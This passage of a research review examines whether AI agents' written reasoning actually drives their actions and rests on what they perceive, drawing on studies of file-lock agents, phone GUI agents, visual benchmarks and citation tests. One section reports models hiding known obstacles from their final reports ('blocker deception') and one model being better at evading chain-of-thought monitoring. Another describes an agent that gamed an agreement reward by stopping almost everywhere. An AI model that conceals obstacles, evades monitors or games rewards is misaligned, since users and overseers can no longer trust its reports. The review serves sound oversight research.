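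Reasoning before each command greatly reduced violations of the rule about locks. For Qwen3-8B, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule fell from 22.8% without reasoning to between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the agent's actions depended on the content of its reasoning. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked, and had the agent write its reasoning for each. They then put the reasoning for the unlocked file into the history where the file was locked, and let the agent choose a command.

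Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither agent had moved the file when using its own reasoning for the same history.

The agents left the file alone in most pairs, but moving it is only one of several sensible commands at any point. An agent may prefer to check a lock or move a different file first. These counts, 43 for Qwen3-8B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, should therefore be compared with how often the agents moved the file after the same reasoning when it really was unlocked, which was in 45 and 41 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed each model's count by at most two.

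This is strong evidence that the actions followed the reasoning. The prompt still showed that the file was locked, so an agent that ignored the reasoning and acted directly on the prompt would have left the file alone. Unlike in many editing experiments, the model had also written all of the supplied reasoning itself, in response to a history that differed in a single fact.

The result is also somewhat surprising, because in the experiments on Python traces and school arithmetic, models often ignored edited steps when the answer was easy to get another way. The file's lock was easy to find, since the history gave it once and it never changed, but these agents did not ignore the edited steps. This is a reason to be less confident that a web agent's simple clicks bypass its written reasoning.

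A further set of pairs included one toggle, so the agent had to update the lock it had read at the start. The table gives the number of pairs in which each agent moved the file, out of 122 for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
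| Written for the locked version | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Written for the unlocked version | 39 | 37 | 12 | 12 |

Without reasoning, both agents tended to act on the outdated lock. When given reasoning, Qwen3-8B again followed the supplied text. Mouseli and Moayedi report that swapping the reasoning changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. This doesn't mean that the model ignored its reasoning, because its action counts also depended on which reasoning it received and not on the history. The swap had little effect because neither set of reasoning often led the model to move the file.

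### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Two further results are less encouraging for a factual layer. Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock in the finished reasoning. The agent's decision whether to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of its reasoning, even when the stated facts no longer supported it. The facts may still have shaped the plan when the agent first wrote it, but this edit doesn't test that.

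They also replaced the reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location, which is close to a perfect factual layer with nothing after it. On the same set of saved prompts, the share of attempts that broke the rule was:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| Accurate table only | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The agents also attempted more moves when they had the table, so the total number of violations didn't fall. Both agents could report the locks almost perfectly when asked, yet they often moved files that the table listed as locked. Apparently they needed to write out the connection between a lock and what it permits, which belongs in the conceptual and procedural layers.

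Outdated notes can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi kept the agents' earlier notes in the prompt, then announced a toggle that made a correct note wrong. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and 10 without them. When it kept its notes but could reason again, the count fell from 31 to 21, so it still fairly often relied on the outdated note or misread the toggle. The layered web agent also keeps its earlier reasoning in its prompt, and a factual layer about the last page may be wrong about the current one.

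Even a newly written description of the screen can be out of date by the time the agent clicks. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents that operate a screen choose each action from what they saw before or at the start of their reasoning, and don't update the decision if the screen changes while they reason. Writing three layers of reasoning before every click probably gives the screen more time to change.

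### When the thought and the tap disagree

In poker and the file system, an agent's command is a word or a short line of text. Agents that work from screenshots often have to give coordinates instead, so an agent can decide correctly what to do and still get the location wrong.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined six agents that operate Android phones, on three sets of recorded tasks. For each step, the researchers compared the reference action with both the agent's action and the action implied by its written thought. In 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, the thought implied the right action but the agent did something else, which they call an execution gap. In 2.1% to 10.6%, the agent took the right action but its thought implied a different one, which they call a reasoning gap.

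One of the six agents, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, also served as the evaluator that decided which action each thought implied. Dong and colleagues checked its judgments against those of two people, which makes it possible to compare the size of the gaps with the evaluator's own error rate. Each cell gives the two gaps combined, followed by the evaluator's error rate:

| Task set | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-7B |
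|---|---|---|---|
| AITZ | 12.9% / 22.6% | 16.5% / 13.1% | 15.4% / 16.0% |
| CAGUI (Chinese apps) | 10.4% / 17.2% | 17.4% / 10.1% | 24.6% / 21.1% |
| AndroidControl | 12.1% / 11.1% | 10.9% / 7.1% | 17.1% / 6.2% |

For several combinations of model and dataset, the evaluator's mistakes could explain the whole gap. The clearest exception is GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl, where the stated reasoning and the action seem to really disagree in at least a tenth of the steps. That figure is approximate because the evaluator's error rates exclude cases where the two people disagreed or could not decide.

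The evaluator also saw the screenshot, so it could sometimes infer the right action from the screen even if the thought was vague, which would inflate the execution gap. The risk is greatest on CAGUI, because AgentCPM-GUI-8B was trained on Chinese apps and chose the right action there 91% of the time. The three largest execution gaps in the study, from 15.3% to 21.8%, are all for other agents on CAGUI.

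Some of the disagreements between stated reasoning and action are also trivial. In the published example of a reasoning gap, a user wants to hear news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent writes that it will tap the back button in the top left corner but presses the phone's own back button instead, so its thought still accurately describes what it is trying to do.

Dong and colleagues conclude that larger models have smaller gaps, but that execution gaps above 10% remain even at 72 billion parameters. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the 7-billion-parameter versions of the same agent have execution gaps of about 9% on the same tasks.

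*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate of disagreement, with the thoughts of an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B contradicting its actions 59.3% of the time. The figure comes from a keyword rule that counts a contradiction if, for instance, the thought mentions typing but the agent taps. An agent that writes "I need to type the city, so I'll tap the search box" and then taps it could fail this test despite doing what it said. Wang's phrase-matching program had the same weakness, so the 59.3% is probably far too high.

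The rule also misses real errors. In one example, an agent has to finish entering 1500 in a calculator and correctly works out that it needs two more zeros, but taps the wrong place on the keypad. The thought and the action are both about tapping, so the keywords match.

Hu and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. They first trained it to imitate examples in which the agent stops or goes back when something is missing, which reduced contradictions to 27.6%. Reinforcement learning then reduced them to 23.0%, or to 17.2% with a small reward for matching the thought to the action. They used the same keyword rule for both the reward and the score, so some of the improvement from adding the reward may only reflect a change in wording.

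A version trained with only the reward for agreement succeeded on 5.7% of ordinary steps, compared with 65.6% for the full method. On "trap" steps, where the right response is often to stop or go back, it still scored 77.4%. It had probably learned to stop or go back almost everywhere, which is an easy way to make its actions match its stated reasoning.

Agreement between an agent's thought and action can also hide a hallucination. In another of their examples, the task is to install Microsoft Outlook, but the researchers have removed the Install button from the screenshot. The untrained agent writes that it needs to click "Install" and taps the place where the button would normally be, so its action matches its thought.

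Some of the real mismatches may come from training data. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes an earlier dataset in which GPT-4o received the recorded action and wrote a short thought to go with it, which raises the same doubt as the layered agent's browsing sessions. *GUI-Libra* lets the model that writes the reasoning choose a different action if it can justify one, then filters out examples in which the reasoning and the action don't fit.

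### Obstacles missing from the final report

Users often read only the message an agent sends when it has finished, not its reasoning or its clicks. Suppose someone asks an agent to total the sales in four spreadsheets, but one is missing. The agent could add up the other three, report the total, and never mention the fourth. The report would mislead the user even if every calculation in it were correct.

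Such omissions have become more common in some tests of OpenAI's latest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

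*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card's summary, which describes these as "known obstacles". If the models knew about them, better perception wouldn't solve the problem. A factual layer could help, but only if the agent recorded the obstacle there, such as a missing file, so that a second model could compare the entry with the final report. The same summary reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so a check that relies entirely on the agent's own account could miss the most important obstacles. A log of failed commands, kept by the software that runs the agent, would be a safer record to compare with the report.

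## When a model reasons about an image, do its steps rest on what it sees?

Such a log can record that a command failed, but not what was on the screen at the time. The layered web agent can copy element names and states from the accessibility tree, but an agent that works only from screenshots has to rely on its own description of the screen.

Suppose an agent clicks a "1 TB" checkbox and then writes "The 1 TB box is checked" in its factual layer. It may have read this from the new screenshot, or it may have assumed the click worked. An agent that makes this assumption will write the same sentence even when the click didn't register. The agent that sent Mark's password to Mike after failing to switch chats probably made this kind of mistake. If many sentences in a factual layer are assumptions, the later steps start from guesses that look like evidence.

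*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to name the color of a bicycle and count the cars in a photograph that also showed a yellow bus. The model wrote that the bicycle was yellow and that there were no cars, and answered accordingly, but the bicycle was black and there were two cars. The answer agreed with the reasoning, so the reasoning may well have been faithful, but it wasn't grounded in the image. Li and colleagues call this kind of grounding "perceptual faithfulness", and other researchers who study images often just call it faithfulness.

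Correct answers don't show that a model used the image either. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered random blocks of the images in four existing tests, and accuracy fell only slightly even with 75% of each image covered. The visible quarter may sometimes have been enough, but models can probably answer many of these questions from the wording and general knowledge.

### Spotting the difference

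To make guessing harder, Lv and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of photographs that differed only by small edits, which changed an object's color, moved it or removed it. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 had one difference and the rest had two to five. An agent faces a similar task whenever it has to work out what a click changed.

For the pairs with one difference, each model had to say whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered yes to both questions for 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones. GPT-4o did so for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. When the difference was hard to see, these models seem to have agreed with whatever the question suggested.

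Some smaller models contradicted themselves less on hard pairs, but only because they detected fewer differences. A model that labeled every pair "the same" would never contradict itself, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of the layered web agent, labeled hard pairs "the same" 90.1% of the time.

Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model misses the difference and guesses. In one example, it overlooks furniture that has swapped places. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right part of the image but writes something that conflicts with it, such as describing two dishes of different food as identical.

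Only the second kind of failure would show that a model perceives something and fails to use it, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Attention shows where a model draws information from, not what it recognizes there, so a model could attend to both dishes and still misidentify one. A better test would be to ask the model about each dish separately. If it named both correctly but still called them identical, the problem would be in the reasoning. Lv and colleagues also don't report how often each kind of failure occurs.

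Their main numerical evidence is a gap between two scores on the pairs with several differences. GLM-4.5V, an open model, scored 92.5% on sensitivity to differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described matched real ones. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying". However, by the formula in the paper's appendix, the sensitivity score depends only on how many differences the model reports. If there are m differences and the model reports n, then

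Sensitivity = max(0, 1 − |n − m|/m).

Under the sensitivity formula, a model that always answered "three" without looking at the images would score between 69% and 77%, given the mix of pairs in the benchmark. Eight of the twelve models scored lower than that. However, the published scores may not follow this formula. It gives full marks for an exact count, so a model's sensitivity score should be at least as high as its share of exact counts, but for five models it is lower. The main text instead describes sensitivity as the rate of detecting that any difference exists. Under either definition, a model could score well without perceiving the particular differences it later got wrong.

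The prompts for descriptions also encouraged models to invent differences. Each prompt included the model's own earlier count, as in "There are two differences in the picture. Can you find them?" A model that had counted too many then had to make some up or contradict its earlier count.

Other results for GLM-4.5V suggest that omission is a large part of the problem. When it said a type of object had changed, it was right 88.9% of the time, but it found only 57.2% of the changes. A reader who checked each statement in a factual layer like this would find few wrong objects but could still miss over 40% of the changes.

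### Strengthening attention to the image

A multimodal model receives an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small patch. Lv and colleagues measured how much attention models gave these tokens. In the early layers, most of the attention went to the standing instructions. Attention to the image declined as the model wrote more reasoning, and declined faster on mathematical problems than on the photograph pairs.

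They designed a correction method called SAGE, which needs no training and changes how the model computes each token in three ways.

- It increases attention to the image by about 10%, and by more when that attention is falling.
- It slightly reduces the influence of the feed-forward layers, which store much of what a model learned in training, when they pull away from the visual information.
- It runs the model again with important parts of the image masked, and favors words that the mask makes less likely.

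If L_main is a word's score with the full image and L_aux its score with the masked one, the last change gives

L_final = L_main + 0.5 × max(0, L_main − L_aux).

In the photograph of the black bicycle, masking the bicycle should lower the score for "black", so SAGE would boost that word. SAGE should not boost "yellow" if the model suggested it only because of the bus.

With SAGE, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's described differences that matched real ones rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, and a score for consistency between its descriptions rose from 38.2 to 43.8. SAGE beat the other methods tested, but about two thirds of the described differences were still wrong, and Lv and colleagues used this same benchmark to choose one of SAGE's settings. Having the model review and revise its own answer lowered the share of matching differences to 27.7%, so more reasoning about the same pictures didn't help.

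### Does longer reasoning weaken the link to the image?

Several other studies find the same decline in attention, and some connect it to hallucination. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five perception tests. They also gave less attention to the image, and longer reasoning reduced it further.

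That comparison doesn't isolate length, because the reasoning models had also gone through extra training. Liu, Xu and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning within the same model by adjusting its hidden states. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose and then fell. Mathematical problems benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did, and an empty reasoning section lowered accuracy on both. A short description of the image may therefore help, while three long layers of reasoning before every click could be too much. These models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the best length for a current agent may differ.

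Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, separated hallucinations in the reasoning from those in the answer. Answers usually contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, and almost never when it didn't. They call this a causal analysis, but they compared outputs without editing the reasoning, so the errors in the reasoning may not have caused those in the answer. A clear photograph, for example, would make both more accurate even if neither influenced the other. Still, models hallucinated less after training on reasoning with the least informative 10% of tokens removed, which is some evidence that wordiness itself contributes to hallucination.

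Attention also predicts errors within a single response. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), the 30% of tokens written with the least attention to the image contained hallucinations markedly more often than the rest. This is only an association. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) offers another explanation for hallucination in long reasoning, identifying divergent thinking as a key cause.

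Researchers have tried to restore models' attention to an image by making them look at it again. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes reinserting the image at intervals or adding a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both methods sharply increased attention. But *ReGround* (2026) finds that how much a second look helps depends heavily on how well the model diagnoses its mistake. For example, if an agent doesn't detect that it misread a label, nothing prompts it to check that label again.

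Training can help a model identify objects correctly without stopping the decline in its attention to the image. In an example from *Remember-R1* (2026), a base model described a blue sphere that wasn't in the image and included it in its count, while the trained model identified the right objects. Attention to the image still fell over time in both models.

The strongest reason for caution about all of this comes from *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026), which tested eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. As in the other studies, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell. Sammani and Deligiannis then removed every image token partway through the reasoning, so the model could no longer access the image. This cut the prompt's tokens by up to 59%, but accuracy fell only very slightly.

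Falling attention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost touch with the image. It may have already extracted what it needed, much as a person can copy figures from a chart and then put the chart away. (Some of the questions may also have been answerable without the image, as in the tests that Lv and colleagues partly covered.)

This result moderately supports the factual layer. If models take in most visual information at the start, a description of the page belongs in that first layer, and the later layers may be able to work without the page. But an early misreading may then go uncorrected. The experiment also doesn't show that the written description was enough, since the hidden states of the earlier text could still carry visual details, as they could with CASE's mask.

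### Zooming in while reasoning

Some models, such as DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, are designed to look at an image again while reasoning. They can call a tool that enlarges part of the image, and the enlarged crop becomes part of their reasoning. This seems to give readers excellent evidence, since they can see exactly what the model examined.

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these crops affected the answers. They used V* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in large images. In one experiment, they had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning and left the crops unchanged. In the other, they kept the text and replaced each crop with a different part of the image that overlapped little or not at all with the original. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. SCCM is their training method, built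 on Pixel-Reasoner.

| Model and edit | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, mistakes in text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes, wrong crops | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, mistakes in text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| SCCM, mistakes in text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| SCCM, wrong crops | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

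Wrong crops made almost no difference for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning, and blame training that rewarded the models for zooming in but not for zooming in on the right thing.

However, the text edit is stronger than the visual one. A mistake in the text gives the model false information, while a wrong crop mostly takes away a closer view of an image the model can still see. A fairer visual edit would show the same object in a different color. The text left unchanged may also have contained the answer. If a model had already written "the umbrella is red" after seeing the right crop, replacing that crop wouldn't remove the sentence. The crop would have influenced the model's reasoning, but the experiment would miss this because it replaced the crop afterward.

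SCCM changes the reward used in training. A second model receives only the crops and tries to answer the question, and the model being trained earns an additional reward if that answer is correct. This reward is larger if the crops are small. Without this incentive, the model learned to select very large regions, sometimes the entire image.

The training clearly improved the crops. Liu, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the crops supported the model's answer, and whether they contained enough information to answer the question correctly:

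| Judged by GPT-4o | Pixel-Reasoner | DeepEyes | SCCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops support the answer, V* Bench | 26.2% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Crops support the answer, HR-Bench 8K | 21.9% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| Crops are sufficient, V* Bench | 41.0% | 59.4% | 75.9% |
| Crops are sufficient, HR-Bench 8K | 34.0% | 25.8% | 44.7% |

It is much less clear that the model came to rely on the crops more. On V* Bench, judging by the percentages, SCCM lost 7 correct answers out of 191 when given wrong crops, and Pixel-Reasoner lost a net 3 out of 183. That difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of mistakes in the text grew much more than the effect of wrong crops. So the crops became better evidence for a reader but, by this experiment's measure, not much more important to the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between their faithfulness scores and accuracy.

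### Checking each step before going on

Li and colleagues take a different approach, in which separate tools check each reasoning step against the image. A small language model first lists the objects the step mentions. A second model estimates the probability p that each object is present, and an object detector searches for it and returns a confidence g. The combined score is

c = 0.7p + 0.3g.

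An object with a score above 0.6 counts as present and gets a value of 1, one below 0.4 counts as absent and gets 0, and any other object keeps its score. For example, if p is 0.9 and g is 0.6 for a bicycle, its score c is 0.81, so it counts as present. The step's score is the average of its objects' values. If that average is too low, the model must revise the step using the tools' findings, including the locations and number of the objects, before it continues.

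| Model | Grounding score, ordinary | Grounding score, with checks | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.2 | 58.9 | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.6 | 56.9 | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 45.7 | 51.7 | 68.1% | 67.8% |

The grounding scores are averages over four sets of questions, and the accuracy figures are for one of them, RealWorldQA. The checks raised every grounding score and didn't noticeably harm accuracy. But they increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's time per RealWorldQA question from 4.7 to 14.0 seconds.

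The improvement in grounding is hard to judge because the same tools guided the revisions and scored the results. If the detector wrongly reports a car, a model that adds the car to its reasoning gets a better score. Li and colleagues also used POPE, one of their four evaluation sets, to train the model that estimates p. People checked the lists of objects against the text and found that they matched almost perfectly, but nobody checked the grounding scores on a large scale. A score near 50 for ordinary reasoning may therefore partly reflect the tools' errors.

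The check also covers only whether objects exist, so "The bicycle is yellow" passes if there is a bicycle of any color. Even "There are no cars" would pass for a photograph with two cars and fail for one without any. In the bicycle example, the revised reasoning corrected both errors, and the tools' count probably helped with the cars. But no tool checked the color, so the model may simply have described the bicycle correctly on its second attempt.

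For a web agent, an existence check would catch an invented Install button, but not a false claim that an empty checkbox is ticked. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) proposes having a multimodal model judge whole statements instead. This would cover colors and states, although the judge could misread the same small details as the agent.

Li and colleagues expect that better-grounded reasoning will also tend to be more faithful in the causal sense, but they didn't measure this.

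### How well current models see

Most of these experiments used small models from 2025, and current models perceive images much better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the best five of 18 recent models answered 96% to 98% of 544 simple questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average was 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and four related versions of a question.

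In Kelly and colleagues' test, perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, and another was the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The failure rates don't represent ordinary use, because every question was selected after at least one recent model had got it wrong. Additional reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, so it is doubtful that an agent can fix a misread screenshot by writing more about it.

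Perception is still a weak point in other recent tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models show consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning about pictures, the most common error in the models' written work was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image, ahead of choosing a wrong approach. Only a few of the errors involved invented visual facts. Most hallucinations in a good agent's factual layer may likewise be misreadings of real elements, which are harder to notice than a button that doesn't exist.

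### What a separate perception step could add

A separate factual layer makes such misreadings easier to find because the agent records what it read from the screen before drawing conclusions. If the agent writes that the "1 TB" box is checked but the screenshot shows an empty box, the developer knows that the error began with perception. Enlarging the image or supplying the accessibility tree would then help more than additional planning. If the description is right but the click is wrong, the error occurred in a later step.

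The layer would be more informative if a separate copy of the model wrote it without seeing the task, because that copy would be less biased toward reporting a "1 TB" link. It could still make mistakes based on what shopping pages usually contain.

An experimenter could measure how often this happens by editing screenshots, such as by removing the check mark from a box or swapping the labels "1 TB" and "2 TB", and having the agent describe the page again. If the description stays the same, the agent either described what it expected or failed to notice the change. If the agent also receives the accessibility tree, the experimenter would have to leave the tree out or edit it to match, since the agent could otherwise copy the old text.

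A description may pass this test and still leave out something important, such as a warning in small print that nobody asked about. A second copy of the same model might miss it too. The test also doesn't show whether the agent uses its description. Checking that would require editing the description.

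## Does dividing the reasoning make steps traceable to evidence and reduce hallucination?

Even an accurate description of the screen is hard to check if a reader can't find what each sentence is based on. A label such as "factual" identifies the kind of step but not the location of its evidence. Here are three versions of one step from the Amazon task:

| Version | What the reader sees | What the reader learns |
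|---|---|---|
| Labeled | "Factual: the page has a link named '1 TB'." | The agent presents this as something on the page |
| Labeled, with an element number | "Factual: element 95 is a link named '1 TB'." | Where to look |
| Checked | The same sentence, with the result of a program that looked up entry 95 in the accessibility tree | Whether entry 95 has that role and name |

A reader might have to search hundreds of entries to check the first version. The second takes seconds to check, although the element number could be wrong. With the third, software looks up the number and can stop the agent before it clicks the wrong thing, even if nobody reads the reasoning. The improvement comes from the element number and the lookup, and an ordinary chain of thought could include both. The label mainly helps the software decide which sentences to look up.

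As the gaming desktop example showed, such a lookup works better for factual steps, whose evidence is in one place, than for conceptual steps. Procedural steps are the hardest to check. No element on the page can confirm "apply the disk filter before sorting by price", so a checker would have to compare this plan with the alternatives.

A program can still check whether the chosen action is possible. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking before each external tool call that the tool exists and accepts the agent's arguments. This would catch a call to an invented tool, but not a valid call that deletes the wrong record.

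### Citations added after the answer

An element number works like a citation, and a model can add a citation after the fact. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the model did this for up to 57% of its citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats their test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and adds a control.

The model answers a question from five numbered passages and cites one passage for each sentence. The experimenters then copy four words from one of these sentences into a passage the model did not cite for it, and ask the question again. In one case, the model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

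The experimenters added words to a passage that the model had not cited for a given sentence. The model's citation then moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. The control reruns the test without the added words, and its rate for these results is zero because the model had not cited the chosen passages for those sentences.

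The control matters more in another version of the test, which adds the words to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, but it did so 100% of the time without them, so the added words don't explain the high rate. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 57% may include citations that the added words did not cause.

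Even the lower rates are open to interpretation. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and after the edit the cartoon summary did contain part of the answer's wording. The result shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the model ignored the Ledger article when it first wrote the answer.

A similar test for a web agent would add an advertisement named "1 TB" to the page and check whether the element number in the factual layer changed to the advertisement's. This error would be more serious than a bad citation because the agent might click the advertisement.

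Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested citations by hiding the cited text. Their model writes each step with the passages that support it. A second model, the verifier, then estimates the probability that the step follows from the evidence, once with the cited text visible (p₁) and once with a placeholder in its place (p₀). For a required confidence τ, which they set to 0.75, the step passes if

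KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) ≥ KL(τ ‖ p₀),

where KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far a probability a is from a baseline b.

When the model had to recall a value from 2,048 tokens earlier, its answers were right 99.5% of the time if its reasoning passed the check and 63.7% if it failed. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, answers were right 81% to 83% of the time when the reasoning passed and 59% to 62% when it failed, although only about a quarter of the reasoning passed. A failed check is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

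Hiding the evidence contributes less to this than the formula suggests. KL grows as a moves away from b, so if p₀ is below 0.75 and the evidence raises the probability, the step passes exactly when p₁ reaches 0.75, whatever p₀ was. On QuALITY the average p₀ with no evidence was below 0.04, so passing mostly depended on whether the verifier found the step at least 75% likely. Hiding the evidence matters for a step like "Berlin is the capital of Germany", which would usually fail because the verifier would believe it without any document and seeing the citation would change almost nothing. But the test measures what the verifier needed, and the model that wrote the step may have used something else.

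### Auditing beliefs before acting

Checking can also happen while the agent works. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a model audit its own reasoning before it acts or saves a conclusion to memory. They call a step faithful, or grounded in this report's terms, if the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence support it.

The model first writes four chains of thought under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. The system selects two that differ in structure. An auditor, which uses the same model, looks for six kinds of problem, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences, and identifies the step where each occurs. The model edits only those steps, and the cycle repeats until the auditor finds no problems or ten rounds have passed.

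In one example, the question was how many people an arena seats. One reasoning chain estimated 3,500 to 4,000 from similar arenas and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged 3,700 as unsupported, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved source.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents:

| Method | Exactly correct answers | Problems found per chain | Chains with no problems |
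|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.7% |
| Full method | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |
| Full method without auditing | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| Full method without repair | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |

The drop in problems is large, but the same auditing procedure guided the repairs and scored the results. A model that keeps revising until the audit finds no more problems will score well even if the audit misses real errors. Scores from people or from an unrelated model would be more convincing.

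Auditing and repair also did not improve accuracy. The gain over an ordinary chain of thought seems to come from generating several candidates, since choosing between two outputs was enough to reach 42.9%. If the answers had depended heavily on the steps the auditor flagged, repairing them should have corrected more answers. Either many of the flagged steps had little influence on the answer, or many of the flags were harmless.

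Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes more computation than a single attempt. If each audit and each repair takes one call to the model, answering one question could take as many as 44 calls: four to write the chains and 40 to audit and repair two of them for ten rounds. In the tests, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered questions. Auditing might be more valuable for an agent that is about to buy something or delete a file, but the experiments didn't test that.

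### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

An audit of the steps can still miss errors the model makes when using them. Karim and colleagues distinguish factual hallucination, in which a model lacks the relevant knowledge, from procedural hallucination, in which it fails to carry out a procedure even though the prompt determines the answer. Procedural hallucination can occur even when the procedural layer describes the right plan, because the agent can still carry it out wrongly, as the poker agents did when they misapplied a rule they had just written.

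Karim and colleagues open with an example in which a model counts how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" by going through the letters and keeping a running count. Its final answer is 6 when the written count is 20 letters long and 8 when it is 30 letters long. They describe the count as correct throughout and blame the final step, in which the model reports the wrong total.

However, "strawberry" has only ten letters, and the errors begin after the count passes ten. The model probably went through the word more than once, and two passes do contain six r's. If so, its running total may have been accurate, and the mistake was to continue past the end of the word. The example still shows that a model can give a false answer even when every line of its reasoning is true.

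Their main experiments are clearer. A prompt states that KEY1 is "apple", adds filler text, states that KEY2 is "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 such questions correctly. Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised that to 399.

When the model wrote the wrong word at a distance of 256 tokens, a simple classifier could recover the right one from its hidden state in 74% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. This was the best of four results. The figure was 39% at 512 tokens, and on a second task it was 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512. In many of the errors at the shorter distance, the model seems to have had the information but not used it, while at the longer distance the information may have faded.

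Repeating the value may help for more than one reason. Karim and colleagues designed controls with irrelevant and wrong reminders, which would show whether the content of the reminder mattered, but they report results only for correct reminders. The models were also small and the tasks artificial.

A layered agent could fail in the same way if it writes several paragraphs about filters and plans between a correct factual layer and the click. More accurate perception wouldn't prevent this, because the agent read the page correctly. Repeating the name and number just before the action might help, and the template's Final Action Summary has room for this. A program could also check that the element the agent is about to click has the planned name.

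### Defining the problem before planning

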